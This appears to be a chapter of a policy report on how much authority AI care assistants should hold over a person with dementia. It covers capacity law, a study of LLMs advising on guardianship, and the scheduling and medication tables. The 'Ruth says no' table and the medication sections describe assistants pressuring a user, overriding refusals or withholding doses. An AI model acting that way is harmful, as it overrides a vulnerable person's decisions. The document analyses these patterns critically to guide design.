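American law is less strict about appointing companies. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, requires the agent to be a "person" but defines this to include corporations and other legal entities. Ruth could, in principle, appoint the company that sells her system, which might leave the work to its software. The company would hold the power and owe her an agent's duties. The appointment wouldn't cover her medical treatment, because the model statute leaves health-care decisions to other laws.

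Changing the definition of "person" to include software wouldn't achieve much by itself. The safeguards work partly because a human has something to lose. In Ireland, anyone who uses fraud or coercion to get someone to sign an assistance agreement can go to prison for up to five years. A court can remove a bad representative, but if it removed a program from Ruth's flat, the vendor could still sell the same program to other people.

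The Irish eligibility rules are still useful to designers, especially those about conflicts of interest. The owner of a nursing home can't act as assistant, co-decision-maker, representative or attorney for a resident, unless the two are close relatives. A vendor paid by Ruth's nursing home would have a similar conflict, even though its software holds no legal role. The director can also require an assistance agreement to state that the person has read about its effects or that someone other than the proposed assistant has explained them. A voice assistant that explains its own terms to Ruth and records her agreement would not meet that requirement.

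### Using a tool or handing over the decision

Ruth's son could lawfully use the system without it having a legal role if he had one himself. Suppose he is her attorney and his power to decide about her routine is in force. He talks to Ruth, concludes that she likes the day centre if she can be home by four, and tells the system to book the early minibus each week. The system then acts at level 5, but it only carries out his decision. If he instead tells it to work out how Ruth should spend her Tuesdays, he is handing over the judgment she chose him to make.

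General agency law has long held that an agent can usually have someone else post a letter or make a booking, but can't pass on the judgment involved without permission. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires the document to permit delegation expressly, and it protects an agent who chooses and monitors the delegate with care. Both rules were written for human delegates, so it is unsettled how courts would apply them to a program. In Ireland, the representative's duty to find out what the person wants also suggests a limit on delegating judgment, because a representative who never looks at a decision is unlikely to have asked the person about it.

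The authority level doesn't reliably show whether someone has handed over a decision. If Ruth's son taps "approve" on 40 requests a month without reading them, the system is at level 3, but in practice it makes the decisions. His weekly minibus rule is much more his own decision, even though it is at level 5. The test is whether he chose the rule with her wishes in mind and would notice if it stopped suiting her. He might not notice from another city, so he would need to ask her about Tuesdays now and then.

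### Who answers for a mistake

American law uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, such a program can make a binding contract even if no human knew about the contract at the time. The program's acts count as those of the person who uses it. Despite its name, an electronic agent is legally a tool and owes nobody any duties.

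If Ruth's system orders a month's tablets at six o'clock, the pharmacy can therefore treat the order as a real one. It is less clear whose order it is, because the account may be in Ruth's name although her son wrote the rule. If he is her attorney for such purchases, he has bought the tablets on her behalf. If he has no legal role, the answer depends on what Ruth agreed to and what the pharmacy could reasonably believe.

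The same statute lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. This might help Ruth if she asked a pharmacy's ordering bot for 20 boxes when she meant two. It wouldn't help if her own system made the mistake. The statute also doesn't apply to a blocked call from a friend, because it covers business and government transactions.

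Responsibility for harm to Ruth depends on the general law and on who controlled what. At level 3, the approver is the obvious person to answer for a bad decision, since they saw the proposed action and agreed to it. But if the system asked Ruth's son to confirm the minibus and also sent the driver her medical history, the vendor would be at fault. At level 4, nobody may have seen the proposal. Responsibility then falls more on whoever decided that silence would count as a yes, and on the vendor if the warning never arrived. It would be unreasonable to blame Ruth for not objecting to a message she didn't hear. At level 5, whoever gave the standing permission should answer for its terms and for checking the results, and the vendor should answer for defects in the software.

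Product liability may help with physical harm. The EU's 2024 directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence. It could cover a defective dispenser that released two doses. Neither product liability nor contract law is likely to recognise the loss of a friend who gave up ringing because the screener kept blocking her. The Irish Act preserves claims by outsiders who lose money by relying on certain void decisions, which might help the minibus company, but its rules for the four roles don't specify who is answerable to Ruth when a representative's software gets something wrong.

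The approver's own authority can also lapse without the software detecting it. If an Irish representative becomes disqualified, for example after a conviction for an offence against the person, any decision the representative then makes alone is void. Ruth's system would keep accepting that representative's approvals until somebody changed the settings, because a password shows only that the approver can still log in. The director can issue copies of representation orders stamped with the date and time, so a vendor with a legitimate interest could check what power an approver held at that moment.

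## Changing the level when a person's abilities change

Ruth's Alzheimer's disease will probably get worse, so settings that suit her this year may not suit her next year. Her abilities can also recover, for example after an infection clears up. Her system's authority should therefore be able to fall as well as rise.

### One decision at one time

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, sets a test for whether someone can make a particular decision. A person can't make the decision if, when it is due, an impairment of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice. The official *Explanatory Notes* (2005) call this a functional test because it is based on how the person decides.

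Suppose Ruth's son wonders on Tuesday whether she can decide about the day centre. She needs to understand roughly what will happen if she goes and if she stays at home. She has to remember this only long enough to choose, so it doesn't matter if she has forgotten the conversation by lunchtime. She has to use the information, perhaps by weighing the company against six hours away from home. She can then communicate her choice in any way she likes, including by shaking her head.

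The law presumes that Ruth can decide until someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that she can't. Under section 1 of the Act, she must first be given all practicable help to decide, and an unwise choice, such as skipping a hot lunch to watch television, isn't enough to show that she can't. But *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (Craigie, Alley and colleagues, 2025) reports that official scrutiny of the Act found such support "rare in practice". Some people may therefore be judged unable to decide because nobody helped them.

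Help also has to suit the person. In *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people in Germany with early Alzheimer's about a hypothetical treatment, and showed 14 of them a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the medicine in its box. These 14 averaged 4.85 out of 6 for understanding, while those who had only the ordinary interview averaged 5.27, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the scan and diagram were distracting or too hard to follow. The groups were too small to show that pictures don't help, but a designer shouldn't assume that a screen full of them will help Ruth.

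If Ruth can't decide even with help, section 5 of the Act protects someone who acts for her in connection with her care. That person must take reasonable steps to find out whether she can decide, and must reasonably believe that she can't and that the action is in her best interests. They needn't be a doctor, so a paid carer could make this judgment about the minibus. A carer who simply accepted the software's assessment would hardly have taken reasonable steps.

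### What a diagnosis, a score or a missed task shows

Under the Act, a condition or behaviour that might lead to unjustified assumptions about a person's capacity is not enough on its own to establish that they lack it. *Let Us Talk Money*, a review, describes a Hong Kong study that supports this rule. Psychiatrists who did not know each participant's diagnosis applied the Act's criteria to everyday money decisions, such as paying bills, and judged 53.3% of 90 people with mild Alzheimer's able to make them. A carer who knew only that someone had mild Alzheimer's would therefore do little better than guess whether that person could make such decisions.

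A single severity score isn't enough to set the level either. Vossberg and colleagues compared their patients with 30 people without dementia and found a significant difference only in understanding. A clinician's rating of dementia severity correlated closely with the patients' understanding, but not significantly with their reasoning, their grasp of how the information applied to them, or their ability to state a choice. Most patients scored near the maximum on those three, so there was little variation for the rating to predict.

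Ruth's system can detect missed tasks more easily than any other sign. Suppose she misses the minibus three weeks running. She may have an infection, a new tablet may be making her drowsy, or she may no longer like where the minibus takes her. Forgetting the minibus is also different from being unable to decide whether to take it. If she wants to go but forgets, she needs a better reminder, which is still level 1.

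The system may report such a pattern and ask for an assessment. A useful report would give the dates, how often Ruth went before, what she said each time and what help she had, but would not guess at her capacity. The system also needs permission to send the report to her son, and it should tell Ruth what it is sending. Its authority should stay the same until someone has assessed her, unless separate emergency rules apply.

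Raising the level is only one possible response to the assessment. Ruth may need more help at the same level, such as a friend on the phone when the assistant asks for her approval. Or a representative may need to approve one kind of decision for her, with the assistant still waiting for approval before it acts.

### Three language models and a medical board

A language model can read a whole case summary, which contains much more information than a count of missed buses. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely three models agreed with a medical board about adults' legal capacity.

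The study used 234 cases that Turkish civil courts had referred to one hospital between 2018 and 2024. In each case, a board of specialists in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology had examined the person and made a joint recommendation to the court. Two forensic specialists turned each file into an anonymous summary without seeing the board's recommendation, and left out wording that might reveal it. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then received each summary with the text of four articles of the Turkish Civil Code, and had to choose one outcome.

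Article 405 puts people under full guardianship if mental illness or deficiency leaves them unable to manage their affairs. Article 408 lets people ask for a guardian themselves because of old age, disability or serious illness. Article 429 provides a legal adviser whom the person must consult about matters such as loans and property sales. The models could also choose Article 406, which covers addiction and reckless spending, or no guardianship. The board had recommended Article 406 only once, and all three models matched it. Their agreement with the board's other recommendations varied widely:

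| Board's recommendation | Cases | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 405: full guardianship | 154 | 95.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| Article 408: guardianship at the person's request | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| Article 429: legal adviser | 18 | 77.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| No guardianship | 34 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| All cases, including Article 406 | 234 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 79.5% |

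Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. The differences between the models weren't statistically significant. For comparison, a program that always chose Article 405 would have matched the board in 65.8% of cases.

The 29.6% for Article 408 should be interpreted cautiously. Article 408 legally differs from Article 405 in that it depends on the person's own request. The summaries given to the models left out whether the person had made one, because the court files didn't record this systematically. Aydogan and colleagues think that this omission and the models' neglect of people's remaining abilities both contributed to the low figure. They didn't rerun the cases with the request included, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. But Article 429 doesn't depend on a request, and two of the models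 still matched the board in only three of its 18 cases, so the omission is unlikely to explain all of their difficulty with intermediate measures.

When the models missed Article 408, they most often recommended full guardianship, and this was hard to detect from their explanations. They missed the article 59 times, but reviewers flagged only four of 702 answers for recommending full guardianship without clear justification or for neglecting less restrictive options. A human who checked only whether the explanation sounded reasonable could easily approve too much restriction. The models also repeated 94% to 97% of their answers a month later, so asking again would rarely expose a mistake.

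The board's recommendations are an imperfect standard for Ruth's purposes. It recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia, so a model could score well by treating dementia as proof of incapacity, which is not allowed under the functional test. The study also concerned a person's general legal status, whereas Ruth's son needs to know whether she can make a particular decision about Tuesday. Newer models may agree with such boards more often, but they would still lack any information the summary left out. Any report that Ruth's system sends should therefore include what she has asked for.

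### Good days and bad days

A person's abilities can change faster than anyone can assess them. *Characterization of symptoms and determinants of disease burden in dementia* examined people with Lewy body dementia, a different illness from Ruth's. Among those with possible fluctuations, caregivers reported that episodes lasted less than five minutes in 36% of cases and five minutes to an hour in 38%. If a system changed its level of authority with each episode, nobody in the house would know what it was about to do.

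*Fluctuating Capacity in Context* (Scott and Ruck Keene, 2021) describes two opposite mistakes. A carer may respect a refusal that leads to serious harm because they wrongly think Ruth can decide, or override a refusal that the law protects because they wrongly think she can't. Her son will hear more about the first mistake, which may end with an ambulance, than about the second, which may leave no trace except a day that Ruth spent somewhere she didn't want to be. He is therefore likely to raise the system's authority after a mishap and has less reason to lower it again.

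English courts have struggled with the same problem. *Fluctuating capacity* (Curtice, 2020) discusses the case of CDM, a 64-year-old woman with diabetes and a personality disorder. In 2018 a judge found that she had capacity when she made appropriate decisions about her diabetes and lacked it when she made "manifestly inappropriate" ones. Local Government Lawyer's *The headache of fluctuating capacity* criticises this for coming close to judging capacity by the outcome. In 2019 another judge treated her diabetes care as one "macro-decision", because her meals, insulin and blood tests all affected one another. Since she couldn't manage the whole, she was no longer considered to have capacity even when she made a good decision.

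A 2023 case concerned PG, a 34-year-old woman with an intellectual disability and autism who could make some decisions when calm but not when anxious. The judge took a "longitudinal view", looking at her condition over time, and found that she lacked capacity to decide about her care and her contact with others. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* explains that the judge thought care workers couldn't realistically reassess her from moment to moment. They still had to protect her autonomy and interfere as little as safety allowed. But another judge, quoted in the Law Gazette, acknowledged that with this approach "the starting point is incapacity". Landmark Chambers' *Fluctuating Capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas* questions whether it fits an Act that bases capacity on a person's ability at the time of the decision.

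The judge's practical argument is strong for care workers in a crisis but weaker for software, which can ask Ruth again every morning without getting tired. The software can't judge her capacity, but it doesn't need to for most small choices, because it can just do what she asks. It can also save harder questions for the time of day when she thinks most clearly. Mersey Care's *Common obstacles challenges and barriers*, a health service guide, recommends postponing a decision where possible and assessing people when they are at their best.

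Raising the system's authority can also hide a person's recovery. Once the system orders Ruth's shopping without asking her, its log contains no new examples of her choosing sensibly, so her son has no evidence that she could do so again.

### Making authority expire

Virginia makes a finding of incapacity harder to keep in force than to reverse. Under the state's *Health Care Decisions Act*, a doctor must examine the patient and certify in writing that the patient can't make an informed decision about the care. A second examiner, normally someone not involved in the treatment, must usually do the same. They must recertify at least every 180 days while the need for care continues. But a single physician who has seen the patient can find at any time that the patient is able to make informed decisions again.

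Ruth's system could work similarly. Suppose a chest infection leaves her confused, and her son, who has the legal power to do so, takes over approving her appointments for 14 days. The system would record his name, the reason, the kind of appointment and the end date. On day 15 it would go back to asking Ruth, unless someone with the right to renew the arrangement had seen her and renewed it. If she recovered after a week, one suitable person's confirmation should be enough to end the arrangement early.

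For a slower decline, a six-month term might be reasonable, with a review booked a month before it ends. The reviewer should visit at a time of day that is good for Ruth, offer her some real choices with help, and write down what she says. If renewal took only the press of a button, her son could extend the term without checking how she was doing.

Putting an expiry date on the system's higher authority has drawbacks. Repeated assessments may upset someone whose condition won't improve, and a missed review could take away help that Ruth relies on. Some reviews could be a short conversation, and reminders should continue after the higher authority ends. If returning to the lower level would be dangerous, the system should alert a second reviewer well before the expiry date. Unlimited automatic extension would leave Ruth under the higher authority for as long as other people kept missing the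 review.

Ruth can also raise the level herself. She might let the system order her groceries at level 5 because she finds the questions tedious, which doesn't suggest any loss of ability. Her permission should still come up for renewal, since she may forget she gave it.

### Instructions that bind a later refusal

Ruth may want to decide now what others should do if she later refuses help. She could write, "If I stop taking my tablets, tell my son, even if I ask you not to." Psychiatrists call a similar document a self-binding directive, or a Ulysses contract. These directives are mainly for people who have severe episodes of a mental illness such as bipolar disorder. The Netherlands has had legal rules for them since 2008, but few people complete one, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

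Virginia allows something similar for health care, including medication. Its rules don't normally authorise treatment that the doctor knows the patient is protesting against. The Code of Virginia's *Health care decisions in the event of patient protest* makes an exception if the patient can no longer make an informed decision and has explicitly authorised an agent, in a directive, to make that decision despite a later protest. In the section's 2014 wording, the patient's doctor or clinical psychologist also had to provide a written attestation when the patient made the directive. If the patient objects to the agent personally, the agent loses authority unless the directive explicitly preserves it.

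The case for such directives is strongest when people know from experience what they are guarding against. Someone with bipolar disorder may have learned that, when manic, they refuse treatment until it is too late to prevent harm. After recovering, they can judge whether the override was right and change the directive. Ruth has never lived with severe dementia, and she won't recover from it to judge the override. Dresser raised much the same doubt against Dworkin.

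The later Ruth, who would have to live with the override, hasn't agreed to it either. *New VSED Advance Directive*, which defends instructions to withhold food and drink in late dementia, offers the reply that a woman who reaches for a drink hasn't revoked her directive, because she would have to understand it to do so. That may be right about the document, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the woman is still thirsty.

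A person's present feelings can also have legal weight after they lose capacity. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court held in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* that people who lack capacity to decide where they live may still give or withhold valid consent to confinement there. They can do so by expressing their wishes and feelings, if they have a basic awareness of their situation. The ruling concerns only the right to liberty and leaves the capacity test unchanged. It could reduce protection for people who seem content, since the safeguards for detention don't apply to someone who has validly consented. But the ruling is hard to reconcile with a setting that ignores everything Ruth says once she has failed a capacity test.

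Deciding when a directive takes effect is difficult too. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that Ulysses contracts usually bind people who are probably still legally competent. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes a stricter rule, under which others can enforce a directive only after an assessment finds that the person lacks capacity for that treatment decision. The stricter rule is better for Ruth because, while she can still decide who should know about her tablets, telling the system not to ring her son simply changes her instruction.

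An expiry date would work badly for the instruction itself, because the instruction would lapse once Ruth could no longer renew it, which is when she wanted it to apply. She could confirm or change it at each review while she is able, and the last version would stand after that. Any override should still cover only one occasion, and should happen only after a human with the right to decide has spoken to her and considered why she is refusing now.

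## Managing the daily schedule

Few entries in Ruth's calendar will need a signed directive, but her assistant handles them all day. Storing her appointments is level 0, and reading them out or reminding her of them is level 1. Suggesting a quieter day for the hairdresser is level 2. Booking, cancelling and reordering the day are level 3 if the assistant waits for her to say yes, level 4 if it gives her time to object before acting, and level 5 if it tells her afterwards.

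Cancelling usually calls for more caution than booking. Ruth can drop a haircut the assistant booked against her wishes, but if it cancels a hospital appointment, somebody else may take the slot and she could wait months for another. Reordering the day is the hardest act to grade because each change is small. Moving lunch to half past twelve and a walk to two may not matter separately, but together these changes could use up the hour when she usually rings a friend.

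### AI-Care and the caregiver's records

AI-Care is a conversational calendar assistant that makes no treatment decisions. Yadav and colleagues built it in three layers. The first handles typed or spoken conversation, the second identifies what the person wants and selects a tool for it, and the third stores the data.

Suppose Ruth says, "Put lunch with Joan on Friday." The software identifies this as a calendar request, loads her records, checks permissions, and looks for conflicts with her allergies or medicines. It asks for any missing details, such as the time, instead of guessing. A small fixed script then adds the lunch, and the assistant tells her in plain words what it has done. If she breaks off to ask about something else, the software saves the unfinished entry and returns to it later with a question, which should help someone who loses track of a conversation. Ruth's request counts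 as her approval, so this is level 3.

The data layer keeps allergies and medicines in a store that only caregivers can update. The assistant uses these verified records to answer questions but can't change them in conversation. Appointments are in a separate store that Ruth can change by talking to the assistant. This division is sensible because a misheard sentence can't delete an allergy, and Ruth's son doesn't get the final say over her plans. But a caregiver can still verify a wrong entry, which the assistant would then repeat confidently.

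AI-Care also logs every change so that caregivers can review and modify it. Ruth could arrange lunch on Monday and find by Friday that her son had removed it, so the system should tell each of them about the other's changes.

Four women with mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia tried AI-Care after using the I-Care platform for four weeks. Their average age was 84. The researchers asked them to add a to-do item and a calendar entry, and to check their allergy list. On five-point scales, the women gave AI-Care average ratings of 4 for trustworthiness, 4.5 for competence, 4.5 for likeability and 3 for seeming human. All four wanted it added to I-Care. At least one of the competence figures must be wrong, because four ratings that average 4.5 on a five-point scale cannot have the reported standard deviation of 1.41.

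The pilot suggests that people with dementia can manage a calendar by conversation. It can't establish much about authority, because the women did set tasks outside the I-Care platform, none of which involved refusing a plan or undoing a caregiver's change.

### ElliQ and other people's goals

ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot, starts conversations itself, so it matters more whose idea an activity was. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) explains that ElliQ presents a caregiver's suggested goal to the user and promotes it only if the user agrees. Healthcare professionals can set some goals directly, such as appointment reminders and medication instructions, if the user connects ElliQ to them.

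Two of the paper's seven authors, Gili Ilan and Dor Skuler, work for Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, and Skuler is its chief executive. The paper analyses the company's documents, mainly its code of ethics, so it is better evidence of what the company intends than of what ElliQ does in people's homes.

The code describes the robot ElliQ's unprompted recommendations as "often trusted and followed" and concludes that the user's wishes should govern them "when possible". That qualifier leaves a lot undecided, especially for a product meant to "drive human behavior change". The code also sets a more concrete limit on how often the robot approaches the user each day, partly to leave room for other people.

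Asking for agreement is a good rule, but if Ruth forgets agreeing to a daily walk, she won't know why the assistant is prompting her. The assistant could remind her that she and her son planned the walks together, and ask if she still wants them.

The exception for clinicians should also be narrower. When Ruth connects a nurse to the assistant, she might reasonably be agreeing to reminders of appointments she already has. But half an hour of exercises every morning would be a new addition to her schedule, so the assistant should ask her about it, as it would if her son had suggested it.

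### How control builds up

Ruth could lose control of her days without anyone overruling her. If her son books the day centre for every Tuesday with no end date, she has to cancel each week that she wants to stay at home. If she had to book each visit herself, she might forget and miss days she would have enjoyed. A booking that runs for six weeks and then needs her agreement again seems a fair compromise.

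Prompts also accumulate. Suppose Ruth's son wants her to walk, a physiotherapist wants her to exercise, a nurse wants her to drink more, the day centre wants her to attend, and the vendor has added a memory game. If each goal gets three prompts a day, Ruth hears 15, or about one an hour while she is awake. Each request is modest, but only Ruth hears all of them. A daily limit like ElliQ's would help, provided she chooses which goals get the prompts.

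Human carers can also run someone's day this way. The judgment *AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (Burrows, 2026) concerns a 25-year-old autistic man with a learning disability living in supported accommodation in England. His barrister argued that staff overruled even his minor wishes to keep to a routine, although the routine was good for him. For example, they would encourage him to complete his personal care on waking even if he asked for food first. They also used his favourite foods and objects to get him to join in activities. An assistant could do much the same to Ruth by offering her radio programme only after her exercises.

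A record of who made each choice would show this happening. If Ruth proposed only three of the 20 things in her week, somebody should ask her what she would like to drop.

### Ruth says no

On Tuesday morning Ruth says she isn't going to the day centre. At every level, the assistant could respond in a way that helps her or in a way that controls her:

| Level | Help | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1: reminds or informs | Tells her once that the driver needs to know by half past nine | Repeats the reminder until she gives in |
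| 2: proposes | Suggests a shorter visit, another day or staying at home | Asks which coat she'd like to wear on the minibus |
| 3: acts after approval | Cancels the minibus when she says yes | Keeps the booking because her son says yes |
| 4: acts unless stopped | Tells her it will cancel at half past nine unless she changes her mind | Tells her the minibus will come unless she refuses again |
| 5: acts and reports afterwards | Cancels this one trip, then tells her | Books an extra day to make up for the missed one, then tells her |

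Even at level 1, help becomes control when the assistant starts working against the answer Ruth has given. At level 4, the only difference between the two versions is that her refusal stands in the first if she says nothing more, while in the second she has to win the argument again for it to stand.

The assistant shouldn't cancel right away either, because Ruth may feel differently after her coffee. If the day centre accepts cancellations until half past nine, the assistant can wait until then and check with her once.

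Ruth may sometimes be unable to make this decision even with help, and her son may have the legal right to make it for her. If he decides that she should go, he or a carer should explain the decision to her, rather than leave the software to keep pressing her until she agrees.

### When a routine becomes a deprivation of liberty

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects physical liberty. If care arrangements deprive someone of it, the law must provide safeguards, including a prompt court decision on whether the detention is lawful.

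In the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, the UK Supreme Court set what lawyers called the acid test. People who lacked the capacity to agree to their living arrangements were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave. UK Human Rights Blog's *A new era for detention in care* (2026) recounts that the purpose of the arrangements and how normal they were made no difference, and that the person's contentment almost never did.

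The UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in June 2026, in the same ruling that separated consent to confinement from mental capacity. Software could have made the *Cheshire West* test easier to meet, because an AI assistant can supervise someone all night. Courts must now consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers apply them. Purpose, normality and the person's own attitude also count, and no single factor decides the case.

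Living at home now weighs against finding a deprivation of liberty. Two barristers who appeared in the case explain in Enfield Council's *Snapshot Guidance for Practitioners* that restrictions at home would need to be more severe to count as one, such as restraint, medication and seclusion combined. The state must also bear some responsibility for the confinement, and that responsibility isn't obvious if Ruth's son arranges everything privately.

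The case of the autistic man shows how much restriction the new test can allow. He had one-to-one supervision day and night, two staff with him on every outing, locked doors and gates, cameras in the communal areas and a highly structured routine. Burrows held in September 2026 that this did not deprive him of his liberty, mainly because the restrictions protected him, the home was relatively normal and he took part in life outside it. The judge did not find that the man consented to the arrangements, and doubted that he could.

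Another judge had found a deprivation of liberty in a woman's supported living placement. The judge thought that whether she would be deprived of her liberty if she moved home would "largely depend" on her reaction, according to Reeds Solicitors' *The First Reported Judgment After the Supreme Court’s Decision in AGNI* (AGNI is shorthand for the June ruling). The law is still unsettled, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy (2026) reports that the autistic man's case is going straight to the Court of Appeal. Three charities that intervened in the Supreme Court called its ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

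Ruth's routine is far from a deprivation of liberty now, because she can walk out when she wants. In a few years it might become one if she kept trying to leave and council-supplied carers locked her door, sedated her and brought her back whenever she got out. Her calendar would be a small part of that, although it would matter if it were also used to keep her friends away. Burrows accepted that restrictions on contact can bring a home closer to a place of detention.

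Monitoring counts as a restriction. Loomes-Quinn (2026) reports that after the June ruling, one judge ordered an itemised list of the restrictions on a person, including any camera monitoring. But a sensor that logs when Ruth's front door opens doesn't keep her in. It matters more whether somebody responds to each alert by fetching her back. Software makes that response possible at any hour, far more cheaply than employing a carer to sit in the hall.

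Monitoring also makes it harder to interpret a lack of objection. Ruth can't object to a sensor she has never noticed. Even if she knows about it, her compliance isn't automatically consent, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), which tells staff to look out for people who feel pressured or feel they are a burden. If Ruth stops arguing with her reminders, either feeling could be the reason.

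However, a reliable log could protect Ruth. Burrows recalls that in the original *Cheshire West* proceedings, care staff rewrote their records after a hearing, removing references to a man trying to hit them and to a worker holding him. Ruth's son and carers should be able to add comments to her log but not delete her refusals.

Most managed routines at home will now fall outside Article 5 and the regular court reviews that come with it. Article 8, which protects private and family life, can still apply. In the autistic man's case, the council agreed to fund an independent advocate for a year, partly so that somebody would review the restrictions. Nobody will automatically review Ruth's routine, so her son should arrange for someone outside the family to go over it with her.

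### What can run at levels 4 and 5

Level 5 suits changes that keep to a plan Ruth has already accepted, such as moving the minibus booking when the day centre changes its hours or removing a duplicate entry. These permissions need limits, because agreeing to a ten o'clock minibus doesn't mean agreeing to one at eight.

At level 4, the assistant can renew something the person regularly enjoys, such as a monthly haircut, if it tells them at two different times and they can still drop it later. It can also cancel a trip they have just refused, because their own decision stands if they say nothing.

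The assistant shouldn't take on new commitments for her at either level, or keep a booking she has refused. It should also get her agreement before cancelling a medical appointment or a plan with a friend, since she may not be able to get it back. If the dentist clashes with lunch with Joan, the assistant can tell her and offer to ring either one. It should ask before rearranging her whole day or putting anything into an empty afternoon, which she may be keeping free on purpose.

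## Managing medication

A prescriber, usually a doctor, decides which drug and dose are suitable for Ruth, and Ruth decides whether to take it. Both decisions are needed, because Ruth can refuse a prescribed drug and might agree to take one that isn't safe for her. The system has no authority to make either decision, so it can do less on its own with her medication than with a haircut appointment.

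### Nine acts and their approvers

Managing medication ranges from noting the time of a dose to crushing a tablet into yoghurt. The table gives the highest authority level that seems suitable for each act as long as Ruth can make her own decisions about treatment.

| Act | Highest level | Approver | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record that a dose left the tray | 0 | Ruth, at set-up | The log doesn't count the dose as swallowed |
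| Remind her | 1 | Ruth, at set-up | Reminders stop when she refuses the dose |
| Unlock a dose | 5 | The prescriber, for the drug and time; Ruth, by standing permission | No replacement doses |
| Watch her take it | 0 | Ruth, separately from the dispenser | Sharing the video needs its own permission |
| Withhold a dose | 5 for an extra dose; 2 for one that is due | The prescriber, for the minimum gap; Ruth, for the lock | A human can open the lock at any hour |
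| Report a refusal | 3, or 5 with her standing permission | Ruth | Reporting against her wishes is an override |
| Renew a prescription | 3 | The prescriber, once Ruth has agreed | Somebody asks her about side effects |
| Change a dose | 2 for her tablets | The prescriber and Ruth | Level 5 only where a device measures the drug's effect |
| Hide a drug in food | None | Not applicable while she can decide | The system never suggests it |

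Watching is only level 0, but it is among the most intrusive acts in the table because a camera would film Ruth in her kitchen every day, perhaps in her nightdress. She may want the dispenser without the camera, so the vendor shouldn't bundle them.

A lock can help or harm Ruth. If she forgets that she has had her morning tablet and asks for another, the lock prevents a double dose. But a power cut or a camera that doesn't recognise her in new glasses could keep her from a dose she needs. If the software held back a tablet because she had mentioned feeling dizzy, it would be changing her treatment. She may be dizzy because she skipped breakfast, and stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. The system should offer to ring the pharmacist instead.

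Renewing a prescription is also different from reordering tablets. The system can reorder repeats that the doctor has already authorised, unless Ruth says no. Once those run out, a prescriber has to decide whether she should still be taking the drug.

### What an unrecorded dose means

At nine on Wednesday, Ruth's eight o'clock tablet for high blood pressure is still in the dispenser. She may have forgotten it or skipped it because of dizziness. She may also have taken one from an old box in the kitchen drawer, or a visiting nurse may have given her one. Perhaps her doctor rang on Tuesday to stop the drug and nobody updated the dispenser. An empty tray wouldn't show that she had taken the tablet, since she could have put it in her pocket and forgotten about it.

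These errors can make up a large share of the doses listed as untaken. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth misses 40 of 1,000 doses and takes the other 960. Because of a faulty sensor or the box in the drawer, the dispenser fails to register 2.5% of the doses she takes, or 24. It would then list 64 doses as untaken, and more than a third of those entries would be wrong. A system that released a replacement for every entry would offer her a double dose 24 times.

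The log should read "still in the tray at nine" rather than "missed". The assistant can tell Ruth that the tablet is there and ask whether she has had one from anywhere else. She may not remember, so it could suggest looking at the old box. If she still isn't sure, the assistant should keep the tablet locked and offer to ring the pharmacist.

How long a dose can wait depends on the drug. A late blood pressure tablet usually matters little, but a delay of a few hours can be serious for someone with Parkinson's disease or epilepsy. The prescriber or pharmacist should enter a rule for each drug beforehand, with the latest safe time and the number to ring.

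If Ruth says she left the tablet because it makes her dizzy, she has refused it, and more reminders would only put pressure on her. The assistant can ask whether she would like the pharmacist to know, since the pharmacist could check the dose. It shouldn't tell her son without her agreement unless the danger is serious enough to justify overriding her. He lives in another city and couldn't do much about the dizziness.

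### A dispenser that recognises its user

HiDO Technologies, a Californian company, makes the HomeCare System, a medication dispenser for people with dementia. It holds up to 90 days' supply, and electronic tags in the bottle caps store the dose and schedule. When a dose is due, the device and a paired phone remind the user, who then looks into two cameras. If the software recognises the user's face, the device releases the dose and films the user taking it. Caregivers and clinicians can receive alerts.

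The design relies on habit because, as Basapur (2026) explains in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, Alzheimer's disease badly damages conscious recall but often spares the memory behind routines such as brushing one's teeth. A machine operated with the same few steps every day might let Ruth keep taking her tablets without remembering the schedule.

Ruth would start each release herself by looking into the camera. This is better than a tray that opens whether or not she is in the room. But face recognition identifies only who is there, and she could be looking at the machine because it is beeping or because a carer has steered her towards it.

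Basapur's usability study involved 35 pairs, each a caregiver and a person with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia. At a clinic in Chicago, each pair watched a demonstration and set up the device. The person with impairment then responded to a reminder, unlocked the device and pretended to take the vitamin C tablet it released.

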